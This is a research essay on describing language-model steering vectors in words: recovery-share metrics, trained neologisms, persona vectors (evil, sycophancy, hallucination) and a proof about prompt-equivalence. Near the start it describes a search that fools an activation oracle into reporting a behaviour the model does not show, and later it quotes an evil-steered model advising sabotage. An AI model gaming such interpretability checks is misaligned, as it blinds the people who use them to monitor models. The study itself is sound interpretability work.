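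The blog post *Dreaming Vectors* describes a way to build vectors from an oracle's answers. The method starts with random numbers and adjusts them step by step until the oracle for Gemma 2 9B, when asked what group of animals the model is thinking about, gives the answer "Bird" a probability above 99%. Adding the finished vector to the original model changed a list of five animals from elephant, giraffe, dolphin, tiger and penguin to five birds, although the method had used no example text about birds.

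The method was unreliable. By the author's rough estimate, most of the examples showed the intended effect about 40% of the time, and a vector for "owl" didn't work. One vector for a male user worked only when subtracted, and another for the same target also made the model answer in Dutch. Nearly all the vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.05 with contrastive vectors for the same concepts, yet the oracle also gave the expected answers for the contrastive vectors. So very different directions can have the same description and sometimes the same effect.

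The author then searched for a vector that would make the oracle give the target answer while changing the original model as little as possible. The search penalised any change in the model's final-layer activations on neutral prompts. For birds, it succeeded in all three attempts. The oracle still answered "Bird" with near certainty, but the steered model listed a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. At more than three times the usual strength, the model repeated itself and never mentioned a bird.

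This vector came from a search for this kind of failure, and the search worked reliably only for birds. An ordinary difference-in-means vector is unlikely to cause the same failure by accident. But the oracle gave the same confident answer for a vector that filled the list with birds and for one that didn't, so its answer alone isn't enough to establish that a vector has the effect the oracle describes. Steering the model with the vector and reading the output would have shown the difference immediately.

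## Does the description do what the vector did when it is used as a prompt?

The last step of the round-trip test is to measure how much of the vector's effect comes back when the description serves as a prompt. The recovery share expresses the result as one number:

recovery share = (score with description − base score) / (score with vector − base score)

All three scores come from the same model answering the same questions, and the base score is for its ordinary answers. Suppose a judge rates sarcasm from 0 to 100, and the model averages 10 ordinarily, 70 with the vector and 55 with the description as a prompt. The recovery share is (55 − 10) / (70 − 10), or 75%. A description that doesn't change the average gets 0%. One that makes the model less sarcastic than usual gets a negative share, and one that makes it more sarcastic than the vector does gets more than 100%.

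The formula gives meaningless results when the vector has little effect. Hiramatsu and colleagues built a vector from unsafe replies, which ought to have made models comply with harmful requests. In three of four settings, compliance stayed at or below its ordinary level. In one of them, the score was 0.015 without the vector and 0.014 with it. A prompt that raised the score to 0.100 would have a recovery share of −8,500%. Researchers should therefore confirm that a vector works before testing descriptions of it, as Bazzani and Mossing did when they dropped their xylophone vector.

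A description can also score well because the vector is weak. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares steering with prompting across five kinds of behaviour. For personality traits, vectors averaged 90.8 on a trait score, against 87.9 for prompting Llama 3.1 8B. For imitating public figures, they averaged only 51.4, against 89.1 for prompting. Almost any sensible description of a public-figure vector would therefore get a recovery share well over 100%, mainly because the vector was poor.

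### What a fair comparison needs

The test questions have to be new both to the describer and to anyone who picked the best of several descriptions. Blasi Núñez and colleagues sample four descriptions of a vector and report how often a single description contains the target word and how often at least one of the four does. A round-trip test could likewise report both the average recovery share across descriptions and the share for the description that did best on a separate set of questions.

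Strength is harder to match, because a vector's strength can be adjusted numerically and a prompt has no equivalent setting. At low strength, the vector has so little effect that any description looks powerful by comparison. At high strength, the steered answers become incoherent. One option is to fix the strength in advance at the highest setting that keeps answers coherent. Another is to adjust it until the steered and prompted answers get the same score for the target behaviour. The recovery share is then 100% by construction, so the test becomes whether the answers still differ in other ways, such as length or accuracy.

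The same judge should score every answer without knowing which condition produced it. Simple counting rules are consistent, but they can miss some of what they are meant to measure. Vitenko measured doubt by looking for English words such as "Wait" at the start of a paragraph. On hard problems at full strength, the steered model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts, and this rule can't detect doubt expressed in Chinese. The switch is also an off-target effect that nobody would guess from the sentence behind the vector, which was only a prediction that the solution would continue.

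The test needs descriptions of random vectors as a control. It also needs a description that someone writes from the training examples without access to the vector. If that description does as well as the one read from the vector, the target is easy to describe and reading the vector added nothing.

Paraphrases also provide a useful reference level. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measures how closely a vector's changes to the activations match those caused by a prompt, and uses differently worded instructions for the same trait as the reference. The same approach works with the model's answers. If five wordings of one description recover between 50% and 90% of the effect, a ten-point difference between two describers is little evidence that one is better.

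This comparison uses only one score, but a vector may have several effects. When Hiramatsu and colleagues steered a model with a vector built from medical research answers, they had a judge name the main concept that steering added to each of 128 answers. The concepts included immune signalling, mouse models, and extra fuel consumption in heavy traffic. The prompt "Use medical research terminology" might reproduce most of the vector's effect on a score for medical language but none of the content about traffic. Scoring the steered and prompted answers on a long list of behaviours would catch some of these differences.

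A measure based on the model's probabilities can cover the rest without a list. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of next-token probabilities is from another. For a description, the calculation would be:

share of divergence closed = 1 − D(steered, prompted) / D(steered, ordinary)

where D is the divergence between the model's predictions under the two conditions. If it is 2.0 for the ordinary model and 0.5 with the description, the description closes 75% of it. Every off-target effect counts here, so a description can recover all of the sarcasm and still do badly.

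Finally, a judge can be shown a few labelled examples of steered and prompted answers, then asked to sort new ones. A judge that guesses will usually get between 40 and 60 right out of 100, so a result of 55 is no evidence of a difference. It is also only weak evidence that the two sets are alike, unless the same judge can easily tell steered answers from ordinary ones.

### Seven new words

In the fullest published test of this kind, Hewitt and colleagues trained new words (neologisms) for seven concepts in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, then checked whether the model's own descriptions of those words worked as prompts.

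They took 700 questions and had a stronger model answer each one three times under a written instruction, such as "Flatter the user in your answer as much as possible." They then removed the instruction and added "Give me a ~flattery answer" to each question, where ~flattery is a new token. The token's embedding, a list of numbers, started as a copy of the embedding for "single" or "accurate", and training adjusted only that embedding.

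The training compares each target answer c with an ordinary answer r. Let g(y) be how much training has raised the log-probability of an answer y. The quantity to minimise is then:

loss = −log σ(β[g(c) − g(r)]) − log σ(βg(c))

σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The first term favours raising the probability of the target answer more than that of the ordinary one, and the second favours raising the probability of the target answer at all. Maximising only the probability of the target answers worked less well, especially for a token meant to make the model overuse the word "like".

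To get descriptions, Hewitt and colleagues asked the model four questions, each worded in three ways. They asked it to list synonyms for the token, describe the answers the token produces, describe the sentiment of those answers, and write an instruction that would cause the same behaviour. They wrote the opening words of each reply so that the model wouldn't dodge the question. Gemini-2.5-Flash then read the replies, along with replies to nearly identical questions without the token, and condensed them into one instruction.

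The plug-in evaluation used 100 new questions. For each concept, the table gives the average score under each condition. The last column is the recovery share, calculated from those averages.

| Concept and measure | Ordinary | Training data | Token | Long description | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text (words) | 778.0 | 1,511.7 | 1,045.9 | 1,060.6 | 105% |
| Short text (words) | 787.1 | 90.1 | 54.0 | 22.6 | 104% |
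| Single sentence (sentences) | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 100% |
| Use "like" (% of words) | 0.3 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 3.1 | 31% |
| Flattery (1–10) | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 97% |
| Refusal (1–10) | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 7.2 | 80% |
| Wrong answer (1–10) | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.3 | 123% |

Hewitt and colleagues measure each effect as a share of the gap between the model's ordinary answers and the training data, rather than as a share of the token's own effect. The token closed 92% of the gap on average, and the long description closed 83%. Among single-word synonyms, the best one per concept closed 39% and the most common one closed 25%. The 39% is somewhat generous, because they picked the best synonym by its score.

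The choice of denominator matters most for long text. The description closed only 39% of the gap to the training data, but the token itself closed only 36%, so the low figure does not show a failure to describe the concept. Averaged over the seven concepts, the recovery share is about 91%.

Two of the high shares seem to overstate how closely the description matches the token. The description for short text produced answers averaging 23 words, less than half the length of the token's answers, but the two count as almost the same because both are so far from 787 words. The description for wrong answers is an instruction to give a random word or a string of characters, without complete sentences. The token could produce a fluent mistake, as when the model answered that you measure the water in a glass with a really big spoon. A judge scoring only for wrongness would rate both highly, but a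 judge comparing them blind would probably tell them apart immediately.

The experiment also has no random-token control, and all seven concepts began as instructions in plain English. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, tested how well such an instruction works as a prompt. They trained two tokens in Mistral 7B, one for answers under 50 words and one for answers suited to schoolchildren. On the same measure, the original instruction for short answers closed 94.8% of the gap to the training data, and the token closed 95.5%. For child-friendly answers, the instruction closed 85.7% and the token only 69.2%. So a good written description can work better than the trained token. Park and colleagues also asked the model for synonyms and got sensible ones such as "succinct" and "childlike", and invented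 ones such as "poornessily", but they didn't try any of them as prompts.

### The word "like"

The description clearly failed for only one of the seven concepts, and that concept was among the easiest to put into words. The instruction behind its training data was to "use the word 'like' as much as possible." The token reproduced 103% of the gap to the training data, while the long description reproduced only 32%.

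The model uses "like" as a filler throughout its replies to the questionnaire. In one, it explains that it is "like, a collection of data", and in another that it will be really helpful, "like, a little bit". In none of the twelve does it say that it uses the word unusually often. Gemini did notice, and its instruction includes a request for fillers such as "like" and "you know?", but in the middle of a paragraph about a solitary, introspective tone, short simple sentences, and being an artificial entity. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini picked up the habit from the replies rather than from anything the model had explained.

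The solitary tone probably comes from the training method. The token's embedding started as the embedding of "single", and when Hewitt and colleagues asked for synonyms, the model listed "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The short-text token started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". In both cases the model seems to have described the token's starting word along with what the token learned in training. Asking for an "accurate" answer, without any training, closed 27% of the gap for short text.

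The describer clearly failed, but that may not fully explain the 32% result. Hewitt and colleagues don't report how often Gemma uses "like" when told to directly. When they put ten examples of the concept in the prompt, Gemma closed 13% of the gap and Gemini-2.5-Flash closed 140%, so Gemma may be bad at following this kind of prompt. Prompting Gemma with the original instruction would test this. If it reached 100%, the description would account for the whole shortfall.

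*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* also finds that a vector's behaviour leaks into the model's description of it, and shows a way to reduce this. The experiment trained four input vectors to imitate the instruction "Be concise" in Gemma-3-4B-IT. When the vectors stood alone before the user's message, the model's descriptions of them included "Rewrite." When they were trained inside phrases such as "Be ___" and "Act ___", the model described them as "Be concise." Similarly, the model had described a soft prompt for Spanish in Spanish, but after training inside phrases it gave the description "Please respond in Spanish." The paper suggests that the phrase gives the vectors the role of a word, which the model can then discuss. This can't be the full explanation, because Hewitt and colleagues also trained their tokens inside a phrase, and the behaviour of the "like" token still leaked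 into its description.

### A word that works without explaining anything

In an earlier, informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues prompted Gemma for ten synonyms of a token trained on single-sentence answers. Gemma's output described the token as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed synonyms including "no", "absence" and "lack". None of this looked useful, but they tested "lack" by ending each question with "Give me a lack answer."

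With "lack" in the prompt, the average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Answers in the training data averaged 1.2 sentences, so the word closed (42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2), or 65%, of the gap. Asked for a tiramisu recipe, the model listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, and finished with "Repeat." The word also shortened Gemini-2.5-Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

The 65% needs some care, because an answer of nearly 16 sentences is still much longer than one sentence. On a log scale, which compares ratios of length instead of differences, "lack" closes only 28% of the gap. The strangeness of the request doesn't fully explain the effect, since "Give me a record answer" is about as strange and left the average at 42.8 sentences.

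Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that a person would not connect with a behaviour but that reliably produce it. "Unrivaled" made answers more flattering, closing 25% of the gap, and "tiny" closed 24% of the gap for wrong answers. Conversely, a person would accept "detailed" as a description of long text, but asking for a detailed answer made Gemma's answers slightly shorter than usual. "Lengthy" closed only 13% of the gap.

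In the blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt defends "lack" as the better description. When asked for a single-sentence answer, Gemma doesn't adopt the terse tone that both "lack" and the token produce. On this view, the researchers' own label left something out. That's a fair point, but "terse and clipped, like a telegram" might also capture the tone, and a person could understand it.

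A high recovery share therefore shows that a text works on a model, but not whether people learn anything from reading it. "Lack" is fine as a prompt but close to useless for someone who wants to know what the vector does. A simple extra check is to show the description to people who haven't seen the answers and ask them to predict the behaviour. A second language model would be a poor substitute, because Gemini responded to "lack" much as Gemma did.

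### The concept that nobody described

Hewitt and colleagues trained one token whose target is much closer to what people mean by ineffable. The token's target is a "likely" answer, which a Gemini model must give a higher average probability than a reference answer, by a set margin. They collected examples by sampling many answers from Gemini and keeping those that passed, not by using an instruction to produce them. They trained this token together with one for short answers and one for answers with more numbers.

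With the "likely" token in the prompt, 67% of Gemma's answers met the definition, compared with 28% with five examples instead. This is the best evidence in the paper that training a token can convey something a prompt doesn't. But the comparison is with examples rather than a description. Hewitt and colleagues report no description of the "likely" token and no plug-in result for one, so the token's recovery share is unknown.

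The paper's own figures suggest that "Answer briefly" is a description worth trying and could well recover a good part of the effect. The token for short answers, used alone, made 72% of answers likely, more than the "likely" token did. Five examples of short answers made 52% likely, nearly twice as many as five examples of likely answers did. "Answer briefly" probably wouldn't recover all of the effect, though. When the prompt asked for an answer that was both numerical and likely, 24% of answers were likely although only 4% were short. With examples, 11% were likely and 6% were short.

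### From tokens to steering vectors

A neologism is an input token, so its embedding enters before the first layer and only where the word appears in the prompt, while a steering vector usually acts on the residual stream at every token, partway through the model. Unlike a steering vector, a neologism also has to be used in a sentence, and its effect depends on the wording. Tokens that Hewitt and colleagues trained with a single phrase closed 101% of the gap when the prompt used that phrase, but 75% on average over a wider set of phrases. Replacing a word with other words is a smaller step than replacing a vector with words, so the 91% average may be too optimistic for steering vectors.

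As of December 2026, no published study seems to have described an ordinary residual-stream steering vector, used that description as a prompt, and reported what share of the vector's effect the prompt recovered. Several come close. Hiramatsu and colleagues check whether steered answers fit a description, which is only half of the test. Vitenko derives a vector from edited text, but the concise-answer prompt in that experiment was a guess at the target, not a description read from the vector. The prompts in *What Can We Actually Steer?* also come from the names of the behaviours, not from the vectors. In a related experiment with an "evil" vector, a prompt did draw on a recovered description, but it deliberately omitted the evil content.

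*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* comes closest to this test but falls short of it. One of its targets is a steering vector that moves a model away from its usual helpful-assistant manner. Asked to describe a perfect morning, the steered model wrote brooding literary prose about damp and sea-slate. No instruction defined this style, so it is a much better test case than flattery or brevity. A soft prompt trained inside a phrase to imitate the vector closed 66% of the divergence. The model's descriptions of the soft prompt included "Emulate J.G. Ballard", "Be a dark, brooding, and intensely self-aware narrator", and "Be like a Bijagalese windjammer", which refers to nothing real.

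The experiment does not try any of the descriptions as prompts. This would take little compute, but the results would need to be compared directly with the steered model's answers, because the soft prompt is an imperfect copy. A description might reproduce the soft prompt perfectly and still miss whatever the copy had lost. The windjammer would also be worth testing, because if it worked as well as the brooding narrator, it would be another case like "lack".

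## What does it mean when the model's description differs from the vector's name?

Researchers usually name a steering vector before they know what it does. Anthropic's method for building persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits, starts with a trait's name and a short description. Software turns these into prompts that bring out opposite behaviours, such as evil and harmless answers. Researchers then name the difference-in-means vector from the two sets of answers after the trait, even if the answers also differed in other ways.

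When a model's description of a vector disagrees with the vector's name, the description may be more accurate than the name. It may also be wrong, or describe a different part of the same effect. In two sets of experiments, researchers got such descriptions indirectly. They trained a new input to imitate the steered behaviour, then asked the model what the input meant.

### An "evil" vector described as dread

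One experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, followed Anthropic's recipe exactly for the traits evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The evil vector worked well. GPT-4.1-mini gave the steered answers an average evil score of 92.89 out of 100. When the steered model was asked for an instruction that would produce its current behaviour, its answers were somewhat incoherent but recognisably evil.

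The experimenter then trained one neologism on the answers used to build the vector, which the model had written when prompted to be evil, and another on answers the model wrote while steered with the vector. The model's answers about the first neologism were plainly evil. A judge condensed many of its answers about the second into a single instruction, which was mainly about masochistic, existential dread and secondarily about evil.

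The second token still made the model evil, with an average score of 80.21. If ordinary answers score close to zero, the token reproduced about 86% of the vector's effect on this measure, even though the model described it as something else.

The experimenter also measured how far each set of answers points in the vector's direction. An unsteered copy of the model reads the answers, and the projection of its activation h onto the vector v is:

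projection = (h · v) / ‖v‖

Answers written with the dread token had a higher average projection than the steered answers, by more than two standard deviations. Answers written with the token trained on the original prompted answers showed no similar difference.

To separate dread from evil, the experimenter prompted the model to be dreadful but not evil. When asked for advice on becoming powerful, the model wrote that the pursuit of power is "a grim mirage" in an uncaring cosmos. These prompted answers projected onto the evil vector about as strongly as the steered answers did, but their average evil score was only 18.71. The experimenter concludes that the "evil" vector is better understood as a dread vector, which produces evil when the model expresses it freely.

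The other two vectors also got unexpected descriptions:

| Vector's name | Main description of the token | Trait score when steered | Trait score when prompted for the description without the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | Existential dread | 92.89 | 18.71 |
| Sycophancy | Warmth | 89.13 | 55.37 |
| Hallucination | Mysticism | High | No large fall |

In each case, the prompted answers still projected strongly onto the vector. But a sycophancy score of 55 is high when the model was instructed not to be sycophantic. Warmth and sycophancy may be hard to separate, for the model or for the judge. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar link in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where steering towards "loving" made the model more sycophantic. The Qwen model's synonyms for the sycophancy token included "crush", "smitten" and "head-over-heels".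 One commenter took this as a sign of infatuation and a fear of upsetting someone new, which is different from calculated flattery.

The hallucination result depends on what counts as a hallucination. Under the mystical prompt, the model tended to correct a false claim and then play along with it. For instance, it acknowledged that John F. Kennedy never met aliens, then invited the user to imagine that he had. The judge scored this as hallucination, which the experimenter considers debatable. Under a stricter definition, the hallucination score might have fallen as it did for the other two traits.

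### Was the vector misnamed?

A high projection for dreadful answers doesn't show that the vector is mostly about dread. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, the first for evil and the second for dread, and the vector were (3, 4), which has length 5. Adding it would make the model more evil and more dreadful. An answer at (3, 4) has a projection of (3 × 3 + 4 × 4) / 5 = 5. An answer at (0, 6.25), which has dread but no evil, also has a projection of (4 × 6.25) / 5 = 5.

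The experimenter also tried the opposite prompt, for answers that were evil but not dreadful. These answers projected onto the vector only slightly less strongly than the dreadful ones, which is mild evidence that dread is the larger part. The comparison is fair because each set of answers came from a single detailed prompt. The original evil answers came from five much vaguer prompts, so the experimenter warns against reading much into how their projections rank against those of the dreadful answers.

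The vector therefore seems to contain both evil and dread. If the goal is to make a model evil, "evil" is a good name for the vector, which produces a score of 92.89. The name leaves out the dread, which is an off-target effect.

Testing the claim that dread leads to evil requires a prompt that asks for existential dread without forbidding evil, which the experimenter didn't report trying. The score of 18.71 comes from a prompt that forbids evil, so it mostly shows that Qwen can follow the prohibition. The experimenter's evidence that dread is enough to produce evil comes from the token, whose meaning is in dispute. If "answer with existential dread" raised the evil score to about 80, the description would account for the token's effect. If the score stayed near 20, the token would have to carry some evil that the description left out.

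Another explanation, from a commenter, is that the examples were a poor sample of evil. The commenter says that truly evil people talk much like everyone else, only a little more sanctimoniously, while a model asked to be evil writes like a drama student playing a villain. Averaging such answers would put the theatrical gloom into the vector along with the malice.

The wording of typical prompts makes this plausible. One prompt for building an evil vector in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a man who "speaks with a quiet malice" and treats every action as a move on a chessboard. But if the Qwen model's prompted answers were already full of dread, the description of the token trained on them should have mentioned dread too. Perhaps the model's concept of "evil" includes villainous prose, and steering strengthens the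 prose more than the malice. Scoring both sets of answers for dread would help settle this.

### One name for several directions

Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide more direct evidence that "evil" covers several things. They built evil vectors for OLMo-3-7B, an open model, from three kinds of text: descriptions of a character, dialogues and short stories. All three vectors made the model more evil, and each also worked on the other two kinds of text, but the cosine similarity between any two was below 0.5. Changing which model scored the examples for selection made far less difference, with the new vectors having cosine similarities of at least 0.93 with the originals.

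They also sorted the steered answers using the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, retaliation for a wounded ego, harm justified by ideals, and cruelty for pleasure. Harm as a means to an end was the most common with all three vectors. The vector from character descriptions produced more retaliation, while the one from dialogues produced more harm justified by ideals and very little cruelty for pleasure.

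These differences may be less stable than the low similarities. In Apertus-8B, a second open model, the similarities were again below 0.5, but the dialogue vector produced more cruelty for pleasure. The vectors were also fairly weak. In OLMo they raised the average evil score from about 2 to between 11 and 14, and the sorting used only answers that scored above 50. Still, a description such as "harm people who insult you" could be accurate for one evil vector and wrong for another, so each description should be judged against the vector it came from rather than the name the vectors share.

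The same vector may even need different names at different strengths. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026), a single vector steers a model towards four different tasks at four strengths. Hewitt trained the vector to do this, so an ordinary difference-in-means vector is unlikely to behave so strangely. But the result means we can't assume that doubling the strength gives more of the same behaviour, or that a description collected at one strength will hold at another.

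### Did training the token add the dread?

A model's description of a trained token can include things that didn't come from the vector, such as traces of the token's starting word. A gloomy token could also make the model's description gloomy, just as the token for overusing "like" led the model to overuse that word in its description.

Token training alone can't explain the result, because the same method produced a plainly evil token from the prompted answers. The steered answers aren't enough to explain it either. A new steering vector built from them worked much like the original but made the text less coherent, and its answers didn't project more strongly onto the original vector. The effect appeared only when token training used steered answers. The experimenter suspects that steered text contains subtle traces of how the vector interacts with the model, and that token training picks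 them up, but has no worked-out explanation.

Another, more cautious commenter sees the result partly as a sign of how hard it is to train tokens that a model will describe faithfully. They also ask how unusual the activations are in the other dimensions, since a projection reduces thousands of numbers to one. Text could project strongly onto the vector but differ greatly from steered text in every other respect.

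The experimenter repeated the work for all three traits with several random seeds and strengths, but only on this one model. The tokens' high scores, coherence and projections generally replicated. This is good evidence that the tokens capture something about the vectors, but it doesn't establish that "dread" is a stable description. Training the evil token from several starting words and having the model describe each version would be an easy way to test this.

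### A wrong name found without asking the model

Researchers can also find a misnamed vector just by measuring its effect. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) built vectors for four emotions in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Each was a difference-in-means vector contrasting 800 recordings of one emotion with neutral speech. A separate classifier then estimated the emotion in the steered speech.

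The sad vector worked. The other three all made the model sound happy:

| Condition | Probability of the named emotion | Probability of happy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 0.163 |
| "Happy" vector | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| "Angry" vector | 0.177 | 0.328 |
| "Surprise" vector | 0.136 | 0.463 |
| "Sad" vector | 0.650 | 0.037 |

The classifier gave real angry recordings a probability of 0.717 for angry and 0.030 for happy, so it wasn't simply mistaking anger for happiness. Adding random vectors of the same size hardly changed the results.

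The mismatch likely comes from a component that the happy, angry and surprise vectors share. Angry vectors built from two different groups of speakers had a cosine similarity of 0.65, only slightly higher than the 0.60 between an angry and a surprise vector from different groups. When Kuli removed half of the shared component, the angry vector began to match its name, scoring 0.288 for angry and 0.162 for happy. Removing all of it reduced the angry score to 0.016. The same treatment didn't make the surprise vector match its name.

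Moshi represents the difference between these emotions. A linear probe at one of the steered layers classified speech as angry, happy or surprised with 68% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. But the subtraction failed to isolate that difference. A judge grading against the label would have marked "sound happy" wrong as a description of the surprise vector, even though it is a fairly good one.

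### A vector with many descriptions

The assistant-axis vector from *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* raises a different problem. The model gave too many descriptions of the soft prompts trained to imitate the vector's brooding literary prose.

Simpler tests in the same work show that a soft prompt can imitate an instruction well even when the model can't reliably describe it. For "Be concise", the plain soft prompt, which the model couldn't reliably describe, closed 97% of the divergence, compared with 99% for the one trained inside phrases, which it could describe. The real words closest to the plain soft prompt didn't help explain it, since they included "London" and the Korean for "became".

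An analysis with a sparse autoencoder suggests why. At a middle layer, the written instruction activated 532 features. The plain soft prompt activated only five of them, mostly features for noise and anomalies. The soft prompt trained inside phrases activated 36, including features for summaries and short answers. That is only 7% of the instruction's features, so a model can evidently describe a behaviour correctly when only a few of the usual features are active.

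For the assistant-axis vector, the model's descriptions of the plain soft prompt were muddled. One referred to the style of a William Blake poem called "The Factotum", which Blake never wrote. Training the soft prompt inside phrases produced clearer instructions, including "Emulate J.G. Ballard" and one to become a conduit for the voice of "Iaeb Jagthos", who doesn't exist. *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026), a shorter account of the work, also mentions the style of William S. Burroughs. It concludes that "no single verbalization captures the full behavior" and that each description covers part of it.

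That conclusion comes from reading the descriptions, not from testing them as prompts. The Ballard instruction could work very well, because a model trained on a lot of Ballard can imitate his style when given only his name. A paragraph that combines several of the descriptions might work even better.

We should also expect this variety because the vector comes from an axis that separates the default assistant from hundreds of other characters. It moves the model away from one role without clearly picking another. Similarly, people asked to name somewhere that isn't home will give many different answers, none of which sums up "not home". A more general candidate may be better, such as "Don't answer as an assistant; write as an intense literary narrator."

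Some of what the model described may have come from the soft prompt and not the vector. The vector's strongest features respond to words for tone, such as "hypnotic", "decadent" and "jarring", and neither soft prompt activated any of them. The soft prompt trained inside phrases did activate a feature for first-person literary writing, which the vector didn't. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* interprets this as evidence that the method brings out a persona implicit in the vector. But phrases like "Be ___" and "Act ___" are easily completed with a person's name, so the training may have introduced the persona. Training the soft prompt inside "Write in a ___ tone" would test this. If the descriptions changed from authors to adjectives, then much of their content came from the phrase.

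The soft prompt trained inside phrases produced clearer descriptions than the plain soft prompt, but it imitated the vector less closely. It closed 66% of the divergence, compared with 76% for the plain one.

### Telling a wrong word from a missing one

The dispute over the "evil" vector is about which ordinary English words describe it. "Evil", "dread" and "theatrical villainy" are all easy to put in a prompt, so a mismatch between the vector's name and the model's description is no evidence that the target can't be put into words. A researcher misled by the name might prompt for evil, get answers without the vector's gloomy manner, and wrongly conclude that words can't capture the effect, when the prompt only lacked the word "dread".

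The round-trip test can separate these cases if the researcher prompts the model with the name, the description, and both together. Suppose the vector raises a model's evil score from 0 to 90 and its dread score from 5 to 70. "Be evil" gives scores of 95 and 15, which recovers all of the evil but only 15% of the dread. "Express existential dread" gives 20 and 85, which recovers 22% of the evil and all of the dread. A prompt that asks for both gives 85 and 75. The vector would then be a mixture of the two traits, and its name would be incomplete. If the dread prompt alone had recovered both effects, the vector would have been misnamed. The target would start to look impossible to describe only if every readable prompt, including long and detailed ones, left much of the effect unrecovered.

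A judge that scored only evil would not detect the missing dread in this example. The same problem affects other uses of persona vectors, such as filtering training data and monitoring for unwanted changes during fine-tuning. A filter based on this "evil" vector might well remove harmless poems about death.

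## Is there always a prompt with the same effect, and can a search find it?

A vector's target is ineffable in the fourth sense if no prompt of any kind has the same effect. Showing this would take a proof, because nobody can try every readable prompt, let alone every string of tokens. A single working prompt would disprove it, and a computer can search for one even if nobody understands the prompt it finds. Researchers have tried both proofs and searches.

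### Why no prompt gives exactly the same activations

Mishra and colleagues prove that, almost surely, no prompt produces exactly the activations that steering produces. A prompt is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so a numbered list could in principle contain every prompt. In a given layer, each prompt produces a single activation at its last token, so the activations that prompts can produce also fit on a numbered list. The space around them contains far more points than any list can hold, and Mishra and colleagues call the unlisted points "holes". Steering moves an activation away from its listed point, and it almost surely lands in a hole.

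To show that the coincidence has probability zero, they build on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), which proves that two different prompts almost surely give different activations. For a steered prompt and a candidate replacement, they define

g = ‖r′ − (r + v)‖²

where r′ is the candidate's activation, r is the original prompt's activation just before the vector is added, and v is the steering vector. A match means that g is zero. As the model's weights vary, g changes very smoothly (in mathematical terms, it is real-analytic). A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or almost nowhere. For example, x² − 1 is zero only at 1 and −1, and a number drawn at random from a continuous range has no chance of being exactly either. So Mishra and colleagues only need to find one setting of the weights at which g isn't zero. "Almost surely" refers to the random weights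 a model starts with, and the earlier work shows that ordinary training doesn't undo the result.

The proof is easiest for a random vector, because setting v to zero gives the case that earlier work already settled. A difference-in-means vector is harder because it depends on the same weights as the activations, and this dependence could force a match. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which no match occurs. They assume that the example texts aren't all the same length and don't all share a token at any position. Chat templates break the second assumption as written, because they open every prompt with the same tokens, but this seems unlikely to make exact matches common. Someone could also build a vector to turn one prompt's activation into another's. This works at one token, but the two runs almost surely differ again at the next.

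Mishra and colleagues also looked for matches in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. Their main test uses an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one that gives the right activation, and moves on to the next position. The algorithm recovered the prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token every time with steered ones.

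When they accepted the nearest token at each position instead, they usually got the original prompt back. In one case, they asked a Llama model steered with an "evil" vector how to get ahead quickly in a career. It recommended sabotaging anyone who stood in the way. The nearest tokens to its activations spelled out the original question, which the unsteered model answered with ordinary advice about goals and networking.

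This test considers only prompts of the same length as the original, which rules out the most obvious candidates, such as an instruction to be ruthless followed by the question. It also ranks prompts by how close their activations are, and by that measure the best replacement is the original prompt, which produces the behaviour the vector is meant to change.

In a second test, with longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues placed up to 64 questions with steered answers before a new question. With enough examples, the Llama model behaved more like the steered model, but its activations moved further from the steered activations. In the other models, this distance grew only slightly. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the examples and the vector produce similar behaviour through different internal processes.

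### Different activations can give the same behaviour

In a figure caption, Mishra and colleagues make a much broader claim that their theorem doesn't support: "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt".

Suppose we shrink a steering vector to a billionth of its usual length. The proof still applies, so no prompt gives exactly the resulting activations. But if the model always writes its most probable next token, a vector this small will almost never change which token that is. The original prompt alone then produces the same text as it does with the vector added, so a prompt with the same behaviour exists.

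Ordinary prompts also show that different activations can produce the same behaviour. The proof builds on a result that different prompts, such as "Answer in German" and "Please reply in German", almost surely give different activations. If different activations always meant different behaviour, no two prompts could have the same effect.

In an appendix, Mishra and colleagues showed Llama-3.2-1B an answer that the steered model had written and told it to copy the text. It did so word for word, but its activations on those words still didn't match the steered model's. This shows that two runs can produce identical text from different activations. An instruction to copy can't replace a vector, though, because it requires the steered answer in advance.

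The theorem therefore rules out an exact internal match but leaves open whether some prompt gives the same behaviour. Mishra and colleagues make a better supported claim elsewhere in the paper, that no prompt reproduces the same "internal behavior".

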